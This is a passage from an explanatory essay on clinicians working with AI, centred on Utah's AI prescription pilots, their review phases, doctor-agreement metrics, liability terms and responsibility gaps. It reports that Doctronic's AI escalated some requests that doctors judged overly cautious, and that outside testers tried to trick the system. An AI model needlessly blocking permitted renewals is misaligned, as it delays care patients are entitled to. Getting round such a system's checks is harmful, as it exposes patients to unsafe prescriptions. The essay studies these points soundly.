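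Specialists compared cardiologists' assessments made with and without help from AMIE, an AI system, without knowing which were which. They preferred the assisted assessment for 47% of patients and the unassisted one for 33%, and judged the rest equal. They found significant errors in 13% of the assisted assessments and 24% of the unassisted ones. The cardiologists could question AMIE in a chat, so it was closer to the partner role than if they had only seen its suggestions.

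Some of these exchanges worked as advocates of partnership hope. AMIE reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist challenged it. In another case, it concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of heart function must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

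But the specialists did not compare these assessments with AMIE's own, so the trial can't show whether cardiologists using AMIE did better than AMIE alone. It does show that AMIE helped cardiologists, and its examples include cardiologists correcting AMIE.

Clinicians in Kenya had the most opportunity to add information because they treated patients in person. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model's help and for 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It did not test the model alone, which would have been hard to justify with real patients.

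Some evidence from real consultations does include the AI's own advice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 461 online urgent-care visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of cases and the doctors' final ones in 67%, though the doctors were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department. The comparison favoured the AI, however, because it left out cases where the AI had low confidence and the reviewers knew whose advice they were rating.

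A better test of the partner role would give doctors access to the patient, let them discuss the case with the AI, and also have specialists grade the AI's own answer. None of these trials did all three, nor did the child-protection trial described earlier.

Dividing cases between people and AI may be more promising than having both consider every case. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the X-rays it is confident about and leave the rest to radiologists, who would see its output only when they are unsure. Radiologists would then not have to weigh the AI's opinion against their own in every case, but the approach depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. Many patients would also have their X-rays read only by the AI.

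Another option is to let a formula settle disagreements. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a system that gives the AI a weight of 0.7 when it works with a junior doctor and 0.5 with a senior one. Senior doctors' accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.1% with the system. A fixed weight stops doctors from dismissing the AI out of stubbornness, but it also stops them from overruling it when they have noticed something decisive.

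### Is an AI a teammate or a tool?

Human-AI pairs can outperform either party alone, but the averages above show that they usually do not. Medical writing nevertheless increasingly describes AI as a colleague. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, for instance, calls it a "complementary teammate" and cites evidence that pairs can do better.

There is a serious case for treating people and AI as a team. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) draws on decades of research into how people work together in settings such as cockpits and command centres. Team members need to know what the others are doing, communicate when the situation changes and trust each other to the right degree. Designers who apply this research to AI will ask whether a system shows its confidence, explains a change of plan or points out a disagreement, questions they might not ask if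 they saw the system only as a tool.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, rejects the idea of AI as a teammate. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that it misleads designers about what computers are good at, and that designers should build powerful tools that people control. Critics like him also hold that a team member must be answerable for their part in the work. A junior doctor who misreads a scan can explain herself to the patient, lose her licence or resolve to do better, while an AI can produce an explanation but can't bear any consequences.

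The two sides are partly discussing different things. Research on teams is about coordination, and a system can coordinate well without being answerable to anyone. The objection matters most when people call an AI a "teammate" to suggest that it shares responsibility, because some person or institution would still have to take on its share.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, in which 776 professionals were randomly assigned to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it, which suggests that AI can replace some of what a human teammate contributes. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals. People who used AI also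 reported more positive feelings about the work.

The AI provided some of what people get from a colleague, including knowledge from outside their own field. But every group with AI had access to the same kind of system, so the experiment doesn't show whether calling it a teammate made any difference. The experiment also had no group in which the AI worked alone. Developing products is also a creative task, and people paired with AI tend to do better on creative tasks than on decisions.

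Knowing that an opinion comes from a machine could affect how people treat it. In a breast-screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist, and were told which only some of the time. The odds of their overturning an incorrect reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. This figure combines cases where they knew the source with cases where they didn't, so the AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to recognise.

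The label "teammate" describes what people can do with a system no better than "decision support" does. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) observes that in most current systems people still only validate, override or defer to the AI's recommendations. The kidney specialists, for example, could accept or reject GPT-5's suggestions but could not question them. That is decision support, and calling GPT-5 a teammate would not have given the specialists a way to get it to revise its suggestions.

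Everett and colleagues' system fit the name better, because it responded to the doctor's reasoning and invited discussion. But a third of the doctors who gave their own opinion first entered only the case and their answers, although all of them changed at least one answer after reading the AI's comments.

The transcripts suggested that the doctor's opinion also influenced the AI, even though the designers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering that opinion. A colleague who has already seen the first doctor's answer can't give a fully independent second opinion, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that they are right. A clinic that wants independent opinions should withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has recorded its own.

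## How is authority handed to an AI, and what happened when Utah let one prescribe?

An organisation hands authority to an AI by letting it carry out a task within stated limits, without a person making each decision. Utah has done this for prescribing. In January 2026 it announced that a company's AI could renew prescriptions for common drugs, and in October another company's AI began prescribing acne creams to new patients. However, in the latest published accounts of the renewal pilot, a doctor still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

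### What passes to the agent, and what stays

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves settling who has authority, who is responsible and what the person delegating wants, as well as dividing up the work. A clinic that let software renew ramipril, for example, would give it a task (deciding whether to renew), permissions (reading the record, questioning the patient and sending the order) and limits (no dose changes, no renewals for more than 90 days, and handing the decision to a doctor if the last kidney test is over a year old). The clinic would still choose the aim and the limits, and it could withdraw the permissions.

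Tomašev and colleagues say that delegation transfers responsibility and accountability, among other things. This works between people, since a patient can ask a junior doctor who took over a ward to explain her decisions. It does not work for software if Porter and colleagues are right that software cannot have duties. In that case, delegation gives the AI authority but leaves the duty with somebody who may no longer see the cases.

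Feng and colleagues (2025) name five roles for a user as an agent becomes more independent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant answers the agent's questions, which is close to the context role. An approver accepts or blocks the agent's proposals, and an observer only watches. In Utah's pilots, the doctor starts as an approver and is meant to move towards being an observer.

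Moving her in that direction lets one doctor cover more patients. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise properly. Nobody has a general figure for AI agents, and the number probably depends on the task, as it does for human staff.

### When is a task safe to hand over?

How much authority to give an AI depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone can undo it. An email can't be recalled once someone has read it, though a draft can be deleted. Similarly, a pharmacy can cancel a renewal for an hour or two, but it can't reverse a dose the patient has already taken. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah's regulators say they are less willing to test an AI on a task the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

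Tasks also differ in how easily their results can be checked. A computer can verify a mathematical proof in seconds, so it hardly matters who wrote it, but it may take months to find out whether ramipril still suits a patient. Prescription renewals look easy to delegate because the stakes are usually low, but much less so given how long an error could go unnoticed. They also depend on a lot of context, which somebody has to collect and keep private.

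Delegating work to an AI saves no time if checking the result takes as long as doing the work. If checking is optional, people may skip it for reasons that make sense to them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker weighs success against effort. The employer loses more than the worker does from a failure and bears less of the effort.

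The numbers below mostly follow the paper's illustration. A worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Working by hand, she succeeds 75% of the time at an effort of 1.2. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and takes no effort from her. Suppose also that she is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort.

- By hand, she gets 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.2 = 3.3.
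- By delegating, she gets 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1.

She does the work herself. The developer then improves the AI so that it succeeds 68% of the time. Delegating is now worth 3.52 to her, so she switches. She has judged her own interests correctly, but the improvement in the AI has lowered the share of tasks done correctly from 75% to 68%. A colleague who can catch 59% of the AI's errors would also delegate, but about 82% of her tasks would be done correctly, because she would redo those where she found an error.

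In this model the switch is sudden, and a small change in the AI or in a worker's skill at checking can cause it. Huang and colleagues built the model to explore incentives, so it can't predict how a particular clinic's doctors will behave. It is still a reason to require review instead of leaving it to each doctor's discretion, and to hire reviewers who are good at finding errors.

### What Utah waived

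Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can grant a company a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Utah Code defines this as permission, on terms tailored to the case, to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The agency that regulates the field, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement.

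Doctronic, a New York company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, obtained the first such agreement for prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* and the licensing division was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lets the company's AI authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents for 12 months. The division promises not to pursue Doctronic for what would otherwise be unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the terms.

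The agreement does not affect patients' right to sue, and a state can't suspend federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The state presented the pilot as a national first. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described an AI that could "legally participate in medical decision-making". Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reported that the system would renew prescriptions without human oversight. That was the eventual plan for most renewals, but the pilot began with human oversight.

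### A renewal, step by step

Ramipril is on Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs, so the man with the sore knee could use the service if he lived in Utah. He would prove his identity and photograph his pill bottle. The system would check the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it found a newer prescription with a different dose, it would pass the case to a doctor.

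Next it would ask him how he takes the drug and why, whether it works, and whether he has side effects or allergies. It would also ask about his other medicines and supplements, recent changes in his health, and whether he has had the right blood tests. It could then renew the ramipril for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it could not change the dose or start a new drug.

A case can reach a doctor in three ways. The system escalates it if the answers conflict or fall outside its guidelines, the patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer it. Doctronic has to tell pharmacists which renewals come from its AI.

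The patient is therefore in the context role, and he has a fair chance to mention the ibuprofen. If he does, the system should recognise the interaction. If he thinks of ibuprofen as something for his knee and not as one of his medicines, he may not mention it, and the dispensing record is unlikely to show it because he bought it without a prescription. A doctor who reviews the case later will read the same answers.

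The agreement sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase by requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 renewals of its own before it can advance, so doctors will check the less common groups for longer.

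Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the second phase the company will check only a 10% sample, whereas the signed agreement requires a review of every case.

About seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare described the pilot as still in its first phase. The state's FAQ, which is recent enough to cover the acne pilot, says the office must approve the move to the second phase, and it mentions no such approval. It also says the pilot's first term ends in October 2026 and that continuing it would require a new decision. So the public record shows that Utah has agreed to let the AI renew prescriptions without prior review, but not that the AI is doing so.

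### The medical board's letter

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members objected that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision because each one requires someone to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this reassessment, they argued, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The letter dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, when the state announced it, but the parties had signed it ten weeks earlier, so the board had gone uninformed for longer than its letter implies.

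The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and reminded them that such letters should come out of public meetings. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. The state mainly argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal.

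That argument covers only the first phase, and the board's objection applies most strongly to the later ones. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction in its own letter, acknowledging that doctors were currently reviewing renewals but objecting to any plan for an AI to approve them without a doctor's review at the time.

The reply also assumes that reviewing an AI's interview amounts to the reassessment the board wanted. It may, if the reviewer has time and can phone the patient. But a doctor who reads only the AI's summary is in much the same position as the doctor with sixty green marks.

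The board's protest had an effect. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had formed a joint working group. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists changes such as outside checks on the company's data and clearer terms on liability. The state also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the drug list.

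### What a visit might have revealed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full medical record. It calls a medical record a clinical narrative and the Surescripts data a fill record. The fill record doesn't reliably show recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. One of the memorandum's examples is the kidney test for patients on certain blood-pressure drugs, which the man on ramipril needs.

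A visit can also reveal things that aren't in the patient's record. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then works out whether the drug is the cause. Doctronic's system asks about new symptoms, so patients could report either one. But it would not detect a limp visually, and it has no history with the patient to show whether a limp is new.

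The state answers that many ordinary renewals don't involve a visit either. Clinics often process them in a queue, where a covering doctor takes only a limited look at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. Most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone, and in Utah this can be a 30-day supply.

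This is a good argument against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor, but the memorandum concedes that the argument has limits. An emergency doctor with no records can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Past tests and trends also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

For a patient with no doctor to visit, a renewal based on limited information may be safer than running out of tablets. The memorandum cites estimates that 22% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider and that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Only part of the second figure is relevant, because Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, and that includes people who can't afford the drug.

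The office considered three options: requiring the medical record or a free video visit, encouraging one or the other, or changing nothing. It recommended encouraging patients to provide the record or have the visit, and having those who decline give a reason. It reasoned that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most.

The memorandum itself weakens that reasoning. It gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which blood tests are relevant, yet both are on the list. It also proposes new conditions for several listed drugs. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test on file. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding and newly started ibuprofen-type painkillers, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. A similar question for ramipril would catch the man with the sore knee if he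 answered it correctly.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Other companies followed. Legion Health obtained permission to have an AI renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. Nolla Health went further and, on 5 October 2026, began offering acne treatment to people without an existing prescription. A patient scans their face with the company's app and fills in a medical history. The AI scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

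Nolla's AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment, which Doctronic's may not do, but the likely harm is smaller. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot excludes tablets, severe acne, minors and pregnant patients. Under the state's rule about harm and reversibility, prescribing an acne cream may be a better first task for an AI than renewing a heart drug.

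The three pilots reduce doctors' involvement in similar steps:

| Pilot | Review before the pharmacy gets the order | Review of every case afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 patients, now 250 renewals in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion (psychiatric renewals) | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
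| Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed safety exclusions |

Legion's figures come from a briefing by the Utah Department of Commerce. HealthDay mentions one reviewing physician for Nolla's first stage, but the state's FAQ and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* both say two.

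The doctor's role changes at each step. While she reviews orders in advance, the arrangement is formally decision support, because nothing reaches the pharmacy unless she agrees. But if she approves whatever appears on her screen, she is in practice in the instrument role. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors are in the loop at this stage, "but the AI is still doing all the work." However, Doctronic's reviewers have sometimes held back a renewal to ask for more information, so they do more than approve whatever they see.

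When review comes after the prescription is issued, the reviewer acts as an auditor and no longer decides whether to issue it. She can phone a patient to stop a drug, but the patient may already have taken it for several days. This delay matters little for Nolla, whose prescriptions are for mild creams and are reviewed weekly. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for the review, although the state told the board that the review would follow soon after the prescription.

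Because she reviews monthly samples, she audits the system more than its individual decisions. She plays no part in the prescriptions outside the sample, which make up to 95% of the total at Doctronic. Those orders would go through in the same way without her, so she isn't even an instrument. In Feng's terms, she is an observer who sees only a fraction of the prescriptions.

Throughout the pilots, doctors who receive escalated cases still decide them, with the AI's interview as background. Pharmacists still check each order, and after the first stage they are the last professionals who can stop a bad one before the patient gets it. The pilots thus rely more on pharmacists as they rely less on doctors, even though the state describes the scheme as changing pharmacists' work as little as possible.

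More delegation is likely. The state's slides asked the board for help with about 40 new proposals, and in October the office approved pilots for renewing long-term medicines and for pelvic-floor therapy. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system that faces less scrutiny than it did at first because it has already been accepted. Nolla is already exploring birth control, and its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13.

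The licensing board had more say this time. Nolla met with the board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician the board chooses will oversee the reviews.

### What agreement with doctors can and cannot show

Whether each pilot advances depends mainly on how often doctors agree with the AI. In Doctronic's first five months, the period covered by the first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and thought most of the renewals were fine without it. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

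The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. Doctors thought that 69% of these escalations were justified and that the rest, about 9 of every 100 requests, were overly cautious. The AI recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests. First reviewers accepted about 66 of these recommendations, second reviewers cleared about 4 more, and about 2 remained in doubt.

One encouraging result is that the AI sent more than a quarter of requests to a doctor, so it was not simply approving whatever users asked for. The state also reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, so part of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

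But the 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. Only cases in which the first doctor hesitated went to a second, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 91% of cases in which the first doctor agreed with the AI. The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They were judging a recommendation the AI had already made, and doctors who decided before seeing it might have agreed less often.

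The state's choice of figure also matters. Doctronic's 91% would fail the thresholds for both Nolla and Legion, while 97% would pass Nolla's and fail Legion's. This comparison is rough because the pilots measure agreement on different tasks, but it shows how much can depend on how agreement is defined. An earlier study that Doctronic gave the state also included two very different measures of agreement with doctors. In 500 urgent-care cases, the AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time, while its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. The company's founders, who co-wrote the study, quoted both figures to regulators.

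A threshold such as 95% is also easier to meet when most cases are simple. Suppose doctors would renew 96 out of 100 requests. A system that approved all 100 would agree with them 96% of the time but miss every patient who needed a different answer. Nolla's other condition, that the AI must not miss a single safety exclusion, is more informative than the 95% threshold, but it covers only dangers that somebody thought to list.

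The early stages include too few patients to rule out rare harms. If none of *n* patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. That is 3% for Nolla's first 100 patients, 1.2% for 250 patients, and 0.24%, or about one patient in 400, for the 1,250 in Doctronic's first two phases. Rates that high would be acceptable for a side effect like dry skin but not for one like kidney failure.

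Sampling has a similar weakness. If an AI writes five bad prescriptions in a month and reviewers check a random 10% of that month's prescriptions, they have a 59% chance of missing all five. Samples are better at finding a fault that affects many patients. Reviewers could find more errors by concentrating on prescriptions for older patients, for patients taking several drugs, and for drugs that require blood tests.

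None of these calculations accounts for the ibuprofen. The reviewing doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate based only on what the AI had gathered. If the patient never mentioned the painkiller, the AI and the doctor would both approve, and the case would count as agreement. Only new information could expose this kind of error. The state could, for example, have a nurse phone a random sample of patients, go through their medicine cabinets with them and arrange blood tests.

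Data on patients' health would be better evidence than the system's agreement with doctors, but there is little of it. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports from the company or the public of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its system's disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found some weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

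The absence of incidents is mildly reassuring, but a doctor was still approving every renewal at that point, so it is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone. A patient whose kidneys were slowly getting worse would also have had nothing to report yet. The office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help in several languages and at any hour, and it expected to measure most outcomes in later phases. The decision to reduce doctors' review will therefore come before most of the evidence on whether patients are better off.

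There is also pressure to make the AI less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning which escalations doctors considered unnecessary. The state has welcomed the AI's caution and isn't hurrying to reduce it. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch and has to pay a doctor to read each escalated case, so the state's claim in its FAQ that companies gain nothing by escalating less is hard to believe.

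### Whose name is on the prescription?

Every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, including those that no doctor sees. Drug Topics (2026) reports that one of Doctronic's doctors will remain the listed prescriber when the AI decides independently. Wenus has said the same of Nolla's prescriptions. According to the state's FAQ, the doctor approves each prescription "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the AI. On this view, the doctor authorises a rule, much as Sheridan's supervisor does, and the AI applies it. That account is reasonable if the named doctor helped to write the protocol and can change it, but false if she joined the company later and only lent her name.

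The state considers the doctor's name on each order a safeguard because it means a practitioner is accountable for that order. The agreement with Doctronic weakens this safeguard, because the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only reliance on the AI is being the named prescriber. That promise is difficult to reconcile with the FAQ's assurance that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched".

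The exemption also requires that the doctor not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider. This has some logic, since a doctor who speaks to the patient is exercising her own judgement and should answer for it. But as worded, the exemption protects her only if she stays away from the case. She would lose it by phoning the man about his knee or taking a call from his pharmacist.

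Patients can still sue. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Drug Topics reports that the company has accepted liability for itself and its doctors. The state now requires companies in the program to carry insurance for AI-related malpractice or cover the risk themselves.

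When state officials read Doctronic's terms of service in the spring, however, they found that the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient bought more than 50 renewals in six months. In a May memorandum, the officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The state now says in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, but Doctronic had been renewing prescriptions for months before the officials proposed the change.

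## Who is to blame when a decision made with an AI goes wrong?

A person deserves blame for a harm if she had control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen. When an AI makes the decision, the people who designed the system or chose to use it often meet these conditions better than the person who signed the result, and sometimes nobody meets them. A doctor isn't blameworthy just because an agreement like Utah's puts her name on a prescription.

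### Control and knowledge

Under the usual conditions for holding someone responsible, the person must know the relevant facts about what she is doing and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives (Matthias, 2004, *The responsibility gap*).

Lacking control at the time isn't always an excuse. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace her responsibility back to that choice.

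A doctor in the instrument role, like the one with the overnight list, usually lacks control and knowledge. She may still deserve some blame for an earlier choice, such as agreeing to sign renewals she knew she couldn't check, or never telling the clinic that the checks were impossible. She deserves less blame if she would have lost her job for refusing.

A person in the context role controls the facts she supplies but not how the system uses them, and she may not know why she was asked for them. She can deserve blame for a careless or dishonest answer, but rarely for a bad decision that follows a good answer.

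A partner has the most of both, since she sees the record and the AI's reasons and can change the outcome. If the clinic's rule gives her the last word, she deserves blame for accepting advice she should have recognised as wrong, or for carelessly overruling good advice. But a bad outcome alone doesn't prove she was careless. If the AI is usually more accurate than she is, she may have had good reason to defer to it. Someone who is a partner only in name has no more control than the doctor with the overnight list.

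### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias thought that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody meets the two conditions. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold someone responsible for something she could neither control nor predict.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that tells the operator what it will do. If it works as described, she answers for how she uses it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers.
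3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so no manual can state what it will do in a given case. Its designers can't read off what a neural network has learned, and making mistakes is part of how it learns.
4. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can therefore predict or control a particular mistake.
5. Human supervision often can't help, because the machine knows more than the supervisor or works too fast, or because paying an expert to check everything would remove the reason for having the machine.
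6. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.
7. Machines will therefore cause harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted itself to the building since leaving the factory, so nobody could have foreseen the delay.

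Developers release many current systems as fixed versions that don't learn in use. But the argument doesn't depend on such learning, because developers still can't predict every output of a large neural network.

Its weakest point is step 4. The manufacturer can predict that some people will occasionally wait too long, though not which executive will be late. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical forecast because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift. Yet people routinely answer for such risks. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner has to justify giving it, even though she can't tell which of her patients will have a serious bleed.

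Blameless accidents also happened before learning machines. Matthias himself describes a technician steering a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Learning machines could make such accidents much more common, including in places where people are used to having somebody to blame.

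### Did somebody choose the risk?

Many philosophers reply that designers and deployers are responsible because they chose to use a system they knew would sometimes fail. Danaher (2022) describes several versions of this reply in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Sven Nyholm compares the people who direct a machine to supervisors, who can be responsible for what their staff do. Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget keep all the responsibility they would have if they allocated it themselves.

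This reply works for careless deployment, but it leaves no one to blame when a well-justified deployment goes wrong. Suppose that doctors who renew prescriptions by hand seriously harm 3 patients in 10,000, and that an AI harms 1. A clinic adopts the AI after testing it properly and telling patients about the risk. One patient's kidneys then fail. The clinic chose this risk, but it would be strange to blame it for choosing the safer option. It would deserve blame if it had skipped the tests, or dropped the question about painkillers to save time.

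Daniel Tigard, another philosopher whose view Danaher summarises, thinks there is no responsibility gap in such a case. Either responsibility traces back to a person, or nobody was a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

Tigard is right that some harms have no culprit. But besides someone to blame, the patient may want an explanation, money for his treatment, and an assurance that someone will prevent the harm from happening again. Danaher cites a European Commission report that treats these as separate gaps in responsibility. The clinic can provide all three even if nobody deserves blame.

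Part of the dispute is about what responsibility means. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace it to an older debate about the importance of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks being responsible means being a fair target of resentment will see a gap in the clinic's case, while someone who thinks it means owing others an explanation will not, because the clinic owes one.

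### Taking responsibility in advance

A person can also agree beforehand to answer for what an AI does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She would gain nothing from the agent if she approved every reply, but she could miss a breach of confidence if she only reviewed overall patterns now and then. The paper proposes that she set out rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect its work and revise them.

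A person who had the chance to take precautions has to answer for what an AI agent does, even if she wasn't at fault. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. They also distinguish four kinds of failure, for which different people may be responsible. In a clinic, for example, a doctor might leave painkillers out of the rules (specification), a developer might implement a good rule badly (translation), the software might not follow the rule (compliance), or a manager might never read the logs (inspection).

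This ensures that somebody will explain what happened, but it doesn't fill Matthias's gap, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. What a person must answer for also depends heavily on luck. Two doctors might write identical rules, but only the one whose patient happens to take ibuprofen will have a kidney injury to answer for. Baum and colleagues discuss luck as an objection to their view.

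The argument applies only to someone who had a real opportunity to take precautions. A doctor who only lent her name to somebody else's protocol had no such opportunity, so she isn't answerable in this sense, although she may have to explain why she lent her name.

### Can designers build in human control?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that designers should prevent responsibility gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control but nobody had defined it in detail. According to the paper, having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person might do nothing more than press a button when a light comes on. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

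The first is *tracking*. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if these changed. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave correct answers for the wrong reason, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

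A renewal system can have the same fault. If it doesn't collect information about painkillers bought without a prescription, it will be right about most patients on ramipril, but it would give the same answer if they were also taking ibuprofen. A developer could test for this with pairs of cases that differ in one fact. The test has to cover both how the system collects that fact and how it uses it.

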